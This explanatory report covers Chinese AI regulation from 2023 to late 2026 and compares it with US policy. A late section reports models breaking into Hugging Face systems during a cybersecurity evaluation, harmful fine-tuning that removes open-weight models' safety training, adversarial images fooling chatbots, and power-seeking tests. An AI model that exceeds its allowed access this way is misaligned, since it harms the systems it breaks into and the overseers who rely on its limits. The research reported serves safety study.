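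He gives two examples of outside influence. Journalists and academics documented how delivery apps pushed riders into dangerous schedules, and the recommendation rule then included protections for such workers. Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding alternative to "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted the term as the name of its second rule.

The CAC wrote the drafts, often with experts from think tanks attached to other ministries. It then brought those ministries in to sign the final version, which gave them a stake in the rule and helped with enforcement. Sheehan found no sign that Xi Jinping had managed the details. State media had not credited Xi with directing the rules, and the rules lacked the uncompromising style of policies he had shaped personally. This is weaker evidence than the history of a phrase, because Xi might have intervened without leaving a public trace.

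Outsiders could influence only some questions. Nobody in this debate would contradict Xi's stated wishes, but how to regulate language models was a new, technical question on which ministries had few settled interests.

### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC published its draft rule on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final version, the Interim Measures, is dated 10 July, and the CAC released it on 13 July. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls this pace unusually quick. The deep synthesis rule had taken ten months to go from draft to final text.

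The table compares the draft rules with the final text. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the draft as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, and the final text is available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
| --- | --- | --- |
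| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Services to the public in mainland China, with an express exclusion for organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that the data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve the data in these respects |
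| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, delete it, correct the model and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Users' identity | Providers must verify it | No separate requirement, though the deep synthesis rule still applied |
| Assessment and filing | All public services | Public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people |
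| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that other laws do not cover | No fine of its own; other laws still apply, and regulators can suspend a service |

The change on accuracy mattered most. A language model produces likely text, and no developer knew how to guarantee that the text was true, so every chatbot on the market would have broken the April rule. A company can meet a duty to take "effective measures" by showing what it has done, even if its chatbot still makes mistakes. The same reasoning applies to training data, which developers collect from millions of websites they cannot check one by one.

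The exclusion in the first row gave laboratories legal certainty that they could train a model, test it and use it internally without filing anything under the Interim Measures. Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead China publishes interim generative AI measures* also points to a new section that promises government support for innovation.

Dropping the draft's fine made little difference. The maximum was only about $14,000, and other laws allow much larger fines, such as up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual revenue under the Personal Information Protection Law. A suspended service would also cost a large internet company far more than the draft's fine.

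The political requirements barely changed. Chatbots still had to uphold "core socialist values" and could not generate content that incited people to subvert the state or split the country. The provider remained legally responsible as a producer of online content, as if it had written the chatbot's answers itself.

### Who pressed for the changes?

The CAC did not publish the comments it received, so the evidence about who influenced the text is indirect. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, used public criticism of the draft by companies and lawyers to infer what the formal comments probably contained. Sheehan, writing before the final text came out, found scholars, companies and officials debating how to keep control of content without stifling a young industry. He also mentioned corporate lobbying.

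Other parts of the government probably pushed in the same direction. On 28 April, while the comment period was open, a meeting of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI, a good environment for innovation, and the prevention of risks. The CAC had issued the April draft alone, as the newsletter Pekingnology notes, but six other bodies also signed the July text. Two of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the economic planning agency, are responsible for promoting industry or research and had not signed either of the earlier rules. Unlike the draft, the final text also cites the law on scientific and technological progress as part of its legal basis.

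The CAC normally adds co-signers at the end, so the signatures don't prove that these ministries rewrote anything. But most of the clauses that changed were ones that critics had called impossible to meet. Most likely, companies and scholars supplied the arguments and the ministries concerned with growth gave them weight. Nobody outside the process can say whose objection changed which clause.

### From finished model to public release

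Baidu, for example, could not open its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone without the regulator's agreement. After presenting it on 16 March 2023, the company let in selected users with invitation codes and took applications from business customers.

The July text requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion. The CAC developed a separate filing, not clearly described in the text, for the generative AI service itself. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement. Developers file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's office in their province, which for Baidu was Beijing.

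For the second filing, a company assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. It then submits an assessment report with supporting documents, such as its rules for the workers who label data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials read the documents and question the model themselves, then pass the application to the central CAC, which can test the model again. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number.

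Officials could be hard to satisfy and did not always explain their decisions. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed its first test for reasons that were unclear to its staff. They asked other companies for advice and adjusted the model, which took months. The regulators were learning too. According to Sheehan, officials at early meetings about the algorithm registry "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies had to explain their systems with metaphors.

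On 31 August Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public, and said that it answered more than 33 million questions in the first 24 hours. Chinese media named seven other organisations in the first group:

- ByteDance
- Zhipu
- Baichuan
- SenseTime
- MiniMax, a start-up in Shanghai
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory

iFlytek opened its chatbot on 5 September and Alibaba followed on 13 September.

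Baidu released Ernie Bot to the public 168 days after presenting it, but only 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, so the CAC must have been reviewing models before that date. Baidu may also have caused some of the delay itself. It used recorded demonstrations in March, which suggests that the product was not ready.

### The tests in numbers

The first companies were cleared before a standard for the assessment had been published. The standards committee TC260 released a draft nearly six weeks later, on 11 October 2023, and a final version on 29 February 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated both, as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) and *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

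Both versions list 31 risks. Eight concern political and otherwise illegal content, such as incitement to subvert the state, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as breach of copyright, and seven are violations of people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

The pass marks are the same in the draft and the final version:

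| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the 31 risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
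| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The company has to check the model's answers by hand, by keyword and with a classification model (software that sorts text into categories). It also needs a library of about 10,000 keywords for filtering and testing.

A company also cannot use a source of training data, such as a website, if more than 5% of the source's content is "illegal and unhealthy". The company still has to filter what it takes from the sources that pass, and the finished data has to meet the limits in the table.

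Blocking every question about politics is the easiest way to pass the first refusal test, but it makes the second harder to pass, because the questions the model should answer include ones about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and heroes. The developer therefore has to teach the model which answers are acceptable. The model's refusal rate on forbidden questions also needs to be somewhat above the 95% threshold, because results vary with the random sample of questions. A model that refuses exactly 95% of forbidden questions in the long run would pass a random test of 300 only slightly more than half the time, while one that refuses 97% would pass about 98% of the time.

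The final version, released in February, is easier on developers. The October draft had banned "erroneous content" from the model's answers, although the CAC had given up a similar demand in July. The final version only asks companies to reduce errors. It also recommends a size for the main question bank instead of requiring one, and a company that fails a requirement can explain what it has done and how it plans to comply. The draft had barred companies from using an unfiled foundation model (a general model that developers adapt for particular products) for research and development. The final version applies this ban only to services based on another company's model. The ban could still be a problem for a chatbot built on Meta's Llama, which Meta had not filed in China.

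Other requirements became stricter. Companies have to suspend service to a user who enters illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. They also have to assess whether their supply of chips and computing power is stable, which was a reasonable requirement because the United States had blocked sales of the A800 and H800 a few months earlier.

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu, Baichuan, SenseTime and iFlytek are listed as drafters of the final standard, alongside universities and government bodies. Zhang Linghan, a law professor whom Sheehan had named as influential in the debate, was one of the main individual drafters.

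### Did the rules hold Chinese companies back?

Some scholars see the Interim Measures as cautious rules that put heavy risks on companies. *A Red Flag? China’s Generative AI Dilemma*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, emphasises political caution and "outcome-based liability", under which a company answers for what its model produces. A developer can be held liable for one bad answer even if it has taken every reasonable precaution, so it has a reason to block too much.

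The filing process added to the work. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2024 that companies were preparing 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times as many as TC260 recommends for the main bank. According to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025), only 64 services had completed the filing by December 2023, far fewer than the number of Chinese models by then. That comparison overstates how much the process held developers back, because many of those models were never meant for the public and didn't need a filing.

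TC260's standard also forbids training on information that China's cybersecurity laws block. Read strictly, this would rule out large foreign sources such as Wikipedia, which has been blocked in mainland China since 2019. The standard requires several sources for each language and allows foreign data in a "reasonable" mix. It isn't clear how strictly companies followed the ban.

The argument that the final rules suited industry is stronger for the rules as written. Sheng, Ko and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the firm Pillsbury, concluded that the final text relaxed several duties and put more emphasis on innovation, and Sheehan added a note to his study calling it "significantly less restrictive" than the draft. Developers then helped write the tests they would have to pass. The rules also did not shut out new companies. Baichuan was founded in April 2023, the month of the draft, and was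 in the first group to be cleared less than five months later.

Chinese developers could also keep improving their models while they waited for approval. Zhipu and Baichuan both released open-weight models in June, two months before the CAC cleared their chatbots. Chinese models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and Ernie Bot's wait of five and a half months cannot explain that gap. A much better explanation is that the best open Chinese models of 2023 used far less training compute than GPT-4.

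The delay set companies back somewhat, because developers learn from the questions people ask and the answers they complain about. OpenAI had collected such feedback from the public since November 2022, while Baidu could collect it only from invited users and business customers. The harm from political caution is harder to measure, because nobody counts the products that companies decide not to build.

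### Filings and binding rules in late 2026

The filing process has become much more routine. In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This is still a noticeable delay in an industry where the leading models can change within a quarter.

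The latest count comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The figures for 2025 and August 2026 are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026).

| End of | Generative AI services filed |
| --- | --- |
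| December 2023 | 64 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration with local officials by the end of October. The simpler route is for products that call a model someone else has already filed, so a small company can avoid the full process by building on Qwen or Ernie. These products must display the name and number of the model they use. ABC Color warns that the totals do not equal the number of models or of companies.

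China issued the Interim Measures as a temporary rule more than three years ago, but they are still in force, as are the two earlier rules. Officials are still working on a general AI law. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the TC260 document on 1 November 2025, and DeepSeek joined the organisations drafting it. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the new standard keeps the 31 risks and the 5% limit on sources. The 90% pass mark for answers is in the main text, but the question banks are now in an annex of reference methods.

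The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so it isn't binding in itself. But its introduction says it supports the filing process, and a company that ignored it would have trouble convincing the officials who review its application. CSET questions how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new models.

The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. Since 1 September 2025 it has specified how providers must mark AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Since July 2026 another rule has covered chatbots that imitate a human personality. It forbids providers from giving users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The CAC's latest list includes one such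 service.

Many products still break the rules. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That product count is over six times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by October. The totals may count products differently, but the gap suggests that the CAC supervises large chatbots much more closely than the thousands of small products.

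## How patchy was AI policy in China, and in the United States?

China's AI policy in 2023 was patchy. The CAC checked what chatbots told the public, mostly for content rather than severe risks, and few rules covered what companies trained and used internally. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned a national AI law that might have filled these gaps, but China still hasn't passed one. American policy in 2023 had almost the opposite gaps. President Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests, but any American company could release a chatbot without asking the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and individual states have since written the main American rules on frontier models.

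### What China regulated and what it left out

Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023), a law firm's guide, notes that the Interim Measures exempt internal research and use. A developer could therefore train a model more capable than any on the market and let its own engineers use it for months, and the Measures would not apply until it offered the model to the public.

Other laws still applied to this work. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026) reports that in September 2025 police penalised a training-data supplier for processing images of faces without the required privacy assessment. But privacy law protects the people whose data is used and does not require developers to find out what a model can do before they release it.

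The main exception came in October 2023, when the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other departments issued rules on ethics reviews of scientific research, which took effect on 1 December. According to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, an organisation doing AI research in ethically sensitive fields must set up a review committee of at least seven people. Researchers must tell the committee what they plan to do, why it is necessary, what ethical risks it carries and how they will reduce them. The committee also considers the researchers' experience and ethics training.

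For some projects, local or national authorities must also arrange an independent review by experts before development begins. The list included three kinds of AI:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect human emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health

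The item on public opinion resembles the test for a CAC filing, so it could cover most public chatbots. The item on autonomous systems could cover many AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. If these items are read broadly, China has had a procedure since 2023 for examining a frontier model before anyone builds it. But Concordia AI found the categories unclear and expected their effect to depend on how strictly officials enforced them.

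A review at the planning stage is also limited because nobody can reliably predict which skills a larger model will have. The committee can judge the developer's intentions and precautions, but somebody still has to test the finished model. China has since issued separate ethics review measures for AI, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state-run news magazine 瞭望.

China's rules were just as uneven in the risks they covered. The tests for chatbots set precise pass marks for political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. The Interim Measures did not address extreme risks such as losing control of an advanced system. Yet in the month the CAC released them, China's ambassador told the United Nations Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

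The gap partly reflects a judgement about priorities. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the academy gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term, but it still recommended long-term monitoring. Such a ranking makes sense only if the regulator would notice a change in likelihood, which is difficult if it sees models only when companies want to release them.

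### Who was in charge?

Several Chinese authorities regulate AI, each within its own field. They include the CAC, the science and industry ministries, the police, who enforce data law, and prosecutors. In August 2025, prosecutors in Shanghai found that a company's model would generate pictures of soldiers with cigarettes and tattoos, which they regarded as damaging to the military's image. Zhong, writing for the prosecutors' newspaper, argues that when each ministry makes rules for its own sector, problems that span sectors can easily go unaddressed.

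For public chatbots, this criticism is not very convincing. The CAC clearly leads, and six other bodies signed the Interim Measures with it. A bigger problem is that the measures are a departmental rule, which ranks below a law passed by the legislature. A lawyer quoted by 钟 explains that courts can use them to judge how careful a company should have been, but not as the direct basis for deciding who owns or has infringed a copyright. The measures require developers to respect intellectual property, but China's copyright law has no specific provision on AI training.

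Courts have had to apply existing laws to AI disputes. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on how to do this, drawing on the Civil Code and other laws. If a chatbot's answer harms someone's reputation or privacy, the provider is liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim notifies it. The CAC is stricter and treats the provider as the producer of whatever its chatbot writes. A company's legal risk therefore depends on whether it faces a private lawsuit or the regulator.

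### The national AI law

A single AI law would outrank the ministries' rules and could put one body in charge. The State Council listed a draft among its legislative priorities for 2023, in a plan that Morrison Foerster dates to 31 May. Government departments would write the draft, and the standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, would then read it several times before a vote.

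On 15 August 2023, the day the Interim Measures took effect, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state think tank, published a model law on AI. It proposed a National AI Office and a "negative list" of higher-risk AI products and services, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*. Anyone researching, developing or providing something on the list would need a government permit. Applicants would need staff who knew how to supervise AI and keep it safe and controllable (Article 25). Providers of listed services would have to ensure that a person could intervene or take over at any point (Article 50).

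The model law had extra requirements for foundation models. Their developers would have to accept an annual "social responsibility report" by an independent institution made up mostly of outsiders (Article 43). Safety incidents would have to be reported to the government (Article 34), and regulators could demand a compliance audit by a professional body (Article 54).

Requiring permits for research was a big departure from the Interim Measures, which exempted research. The permits' effect would have depended on which systems the government put on the list. Concordia AI thought the model law's general risk assessments were probably aimed at cybersecurity, privacy and discrimination, although the drafters also mentioned "emergent" properties of models. It also noted that the academy had not been a key influence on Chinese AI policy.

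Progress on the official law then slowed, and later legislative plans were vaguer about it. On 28 October 2025 lawmakers instead amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethics rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article is in the chapter on what the state supports and promotes, and it creates no new duties for developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* took the amendment as evidence that China preferred to put AI clauses into existing laws rather than pass a separate one.

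Zhou Hui, who led the work on the 2023 model law, argued against this approach in an essay in late 2025. He called the existing rules fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly implemented, and wanted one law to cover AI systems from design to retirement. He also proposed letting the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagreed about whether China needed a comprehensive law.

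Chinese officials have sounded keener on an AI law in 2026. In March, the standing committee planned a law against cross-border corruption but only further research on AI legislation, according to Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). In May, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but the 14 bills it listed for submission did not include an AI law, according to National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a vice-minister of justice also called the law a priority that month.

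In October Zhejiang University published its own expert draft of an AI law. Scholars interviewed in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said it responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many pre-launch procedures and the burden on small firms. On 3 November, Caixin reported, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, again promised to speed up a basic, comprehensive law. She also promised separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so the government now seems to want both a comprehensive law and specific rules.

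Three days later the standing committee passed the corruption law. It also ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization but adopted no law on AI, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

Interest in an AI law extends beyond safety advocates to some people at AI companies. In a 2025 article in *Science*, employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek joined Zhou and Zhang Linghan, the lead drafters of two model laws, in arguing for simpler and more consistent rules, potentially in a single AI law. Companies can benefit from one law if it replaces several filings, so a future law could reduce the checks on developers instead of adding to them.

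### Promotion in the cities and provinces

While national regulators were writing rules for chatbots, local governments were competing to attract the companies that made them. In May 2023, Beijing's city government published measures on general-purpose AI that promised better access to computing power and training data, and "inclusive and prudent" supervision. The same month, Shenzhen announced an action plan that included a city computing platform and a group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion). Shanghai published a policy on large models on 7 November, and Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, followed a week later with one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* describes both November policies as mainly about development. They aimed to increase the supply of computing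 power, build and share training datasets, and promote applications.

Some cities also subsidised computing directly. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2024 that at least 17 cities, including Shanghai, had promised start-ups computing vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000. At the 2023 price of $10 an hour for eight A100s, $200,000 would pay for about 7 × 10²² operations if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. That is slightly more than it took to train Baichuan-7B, but about one three-hundredth of what it took to train GPT-4. A voucher could help a small company adapt a model or train a small one, but it was far too small for frontier training.

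The two November policies also had clauses on safety. Shanghai called for a national testing centre to evaluate large models' capabilities, safety and ethics. Guangdong went further, with plans to sort applications into high, medium and low risk, promote watermarks and give early warning of "risks and catastrophes" from AGI. The Interim Measures had no provision like the one on early warning. Both policies stated local governments' intentions, but neither set up a system for approving companies' models.

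Shenzhen and Shanghai passed the first local AI laws in 2022, before ChatGPT. Both laws mainly aimed to promote the industry, but they also divided applications by risk. High-risk applications needed an assessment in advance and risk warnings, while the others needed only disclosure in advance and controls afterwards. A powerful general-purpose model fits awkwardly into these tiers because they depend on how people use a system, and such a model can have thousands of uses, including some its developer never planned.

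A second group of local laws was being drafted in late 2026. 瞭望 lists drafts in Guangdong and Jiangsu provinces and in six cities: Hangzhou, Guangzhou, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen. Their titles still include "promotion", but they contain more specific duties than the 2022 laws. Jiangsu's draft would require providers to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's rights in areas such as healthcare, finance and the courts. Hangzhou's is meant to stop companies from using AI as a pretext for unfair dismissals, and has a chapter on open-source development.

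The magazine presents these laws as trials for a national one, and China often tests policies this way. But experts interviewed for the article say national law will have to settle who is liable for harm, what rights citizens have and how to handle problems that cross provincial borders. A developer can also serve the whole country from any one city, so a strict local law may have little effect if a neighbouring province is more lenient.

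### What the United States did in 2023

The first American step was a set of voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, made to the White House on 21 July 2023. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, protect the models' weights from theft, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. Many of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available, and the government had no specific penalty for breaking them.

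Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, added a legal duty for companies to report on certain models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures, who held the weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harmful things. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

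By Epoch AI's estimates, the order's general threshold was nearly five times GPT-4's training compute and about 125 times that of DeepSeek's first general-purpose model. The order therefore targeted the next generation of models, and it covered them during training, before the Chinese chatbot rules applied. But it only required reports, so a company that disclosed alarming test results could still release the model, whereas the CAC could keep a Chinese chatbot off the market because of its political answers.

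Trump revoked the executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. 香港01's *與AI共存．二｜當AI越來越強大* notes that this ended the requirement to share safety test results. Biden had been able to act quickly because the order did not need a vote in Congress, which also allowed Trump to undo it in a day.

### Both countries in late 2026

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and covers developers of models above it. The largest of these developers must publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal model use to the state. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

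Trump and many Republicans in Congress have tried to limit such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

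A draft federal bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would bar states from regulating how companies build AI for a period of three years, though states could still regulate its use. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and the most powerful models would have to publish safety plans and pay for an independent audit every six months. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful autonomous action. Companies could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

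Obernolte and Trahan then split it into separate bills. They introduced the safety part, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, but none of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was by then reworking the act to override only less strict state laws and adding disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

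| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensive AI law | Planned since 2023, not passed | None |
| Releasing a public chatbot | Safety assessment and filing with the CAC | No federal approval needed |
| Training and internal use | Mostly outside the Interim Measures; ethics review for sensitive research | No general federal rule; California requires some reporting on internal use |
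| Severe risks | Mostly non-binding standards and policy plans | State frontier laws; voluntary work with a federal testing centre |
| Local rules | Shenzhen and Shanghai laws of 2022, with at least eight more in draft | State laws, which the federal government is trying to limit |
| Next national step | Faster work on a comprehensive law | A revised FRONTIER Act in the new Congress |

AI policy is now at least as patchy in the United States as in China. In *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (Homeland Security News Wire, 2026), a legal scholar complains of an "emerging patchwork" of American rules for particular technologies, such as the 2025 federal law on intimate deepfakes. State law mostly determines whether a developer must write a safety plan. China has one national procedure for chatbots, but a developer can do a great deal of work before it applies.

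### Are separate rules good enough?

The best argument for separate rules is speed. The CAC went from a draft to a final rule on generative AI in three months, while the comprehensive law has not reached a vote after more than three years. Separate rules are also easier to correct. Regulators dropped an impossible demand for accurate answers in 2023, and later added rules on labelling and on chatbots that imitate people as those problems grew. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, says in People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* that trying to write perfect rules early is "unrealistic and potentially stifling". A comprehensive law written in early 2023 might well have missed AI agents.

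Waiting to regulate works well for harms that officials can see after a product's release and then correct, such as unlabelled deepfakes. It works much less well when harm can happen before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. If a Chinese company's unreleased model did the same, the police could investigate the attack afterwards, but the Interim Measures would not have required anyone to check the model beforehand. The case for waiting also assumes that regulators can learn from early, minor incidents, which is harder if companies don't have to report what happens inside their laboratories.

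A comprehensive national law would not necessarily close this gap, because it could keep China's exemptions for research and open-source models. The *Science* article praised both exemptions as good for innovation, though it also recommended more caution with frontier models. California closed part of the gap with a fairly narrow law. China could do the same with one more departmental rule, for example by requiring developers to test their most capable models for severe risks before their own staff start using them.

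## What did Chinese developers and scientists do about severe risks?

Chinese developers took mostly voluntary precautions against frontier risks, which are severe harms from highly capable AI, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. In 2023 some of China's best-known scientists warned publicly about these risks, and more Chinese researchers began working on ways to prevent them. Developers did much less. They have since signed safety pledges, and state-backed institutes have built tests for dangerous capabilities, but most Chinese developers still publish very little about how their models could be misused.

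### What Concordia AI found in October 2023

*State of AI Safety in China*, which Concordia AI published on 23 October, is the fullest account of 2023. Its roughly 160 pages cover domestic rules, international policy, technical research, expert opinion, companies' self-regulation and public opinion. The evidence was mostly public, including regulations, research papers, conference speeches and company statements, so the survey could show which tests companies reported but not which ones they ran in private.

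Concordia concluded that Chinese laboratories had been largely passive about frontier risks. Many had issued ethics principles since 2018, but these were general and did not address the most advanced models. Some companies had described how they made their 2023 models safer, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer.

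The tests that companies reported mostly measured whether a model's answers were truthful and free of toxic content. They left out dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. A model can do well on a toxicity test and still be good at hacking. A toxicity test might ask a chatbot for an insult and check that it refuses, while a hacking test gives the model a computer system to attack and measures how far it gets, ideally after the testers have done what they can to stop it from refusing.

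Companies were testing roughly what the regulator asked for. The final TC260 standard of February 2024 mentioned deception, self-replication, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons as longer-term risks, but included no concrete measures for them.

Concordia has a stake in the subject it reports on. The Beijing organisation promotes AI safety, advises on Chinese policy and has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It disclosed these fees in its follow-up report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), and said that it had no government funding or affiliation. It also wants foreign governments to cooperate with China, so it has a reason to present Chinese officials and companies as willing partners. Its finding that companies were passive is more credible because it goes against that interest, but its more hopeful remarks about "growing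 interest" in safety deserve more caution.

### Research grew, with little money

The survey identified at least 13 notable Chinese laboratories that had published safety research in the previous year. Much of this research was about improving RLHF or about robustness, which is how well a model resists attempts to trick it.

That autumn, Zhu Jun's team at Tsinghua University altered images so that AI models would misread them. They designed the images using models whose internal workings they could see, then tested them on commercial chatbots. The images fooled Google's Bard 22% of the time, Microsoft's Bing Chat 26%, OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 86%.

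The other experiment was more worrying for open-weight models. Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara further trained several of them, including Llama 2 and Baichuan 2, on just 100 harmful examples, which took about one hour on a single GPU. The models then produced harmful content despite their safety training, but remained useful for ordinary tasks. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are now open-weight, so anyone who downloads one can try the same thing.

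In its May 2024 follow-up, Concordia AI counted papers by Chinese authors on the safety of large models or of AI used in science. The number rose from about six a month for most of 2023 to nearly 15 a month over the following half-year. Some of the new work filled gaps noted in the first survey. For example, Shanghai AI Laboratory built a benchmark with questions on biological harm and cyberattacks, and a group at Tianjin University tested models for power-seeking.

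Concordia's count of leading research groups fell from 13 to 11, but only because it now required each group to have a senior researcher with at least three relevant papers. The paper count is also fairly generous, since it includes work on watermarks and detecting deepfakes. Most of the groups were in universities and had no say over what companies released.

Funding for safety research was limited. In Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, estimated that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't get enough money for it. China's main science foundation then issued its first calls for projects on aligning models with human values. One call offered 3 million yuan (about $400,000) in total, and only two of its six research topics concerned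 safety.

Private donors have not filled the gap. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (October 2026) reports that independent safety work in China still has almost no money, even though the country has 539 billionaires. Chinese charities must operate under the party's leadership, and the rules make it hard to fund independent organisations. The article argues that lack of money holds Chinese safety work back more than ideology does. That would help explain why so much of it takes place in universities and state-backed laboratories.

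### The scientists who signed, and the doubters

Chinese experts signed both of the well-known open letters on AI risk in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's letter in March called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety's single-sentence statement in May put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed both. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, signed the second.

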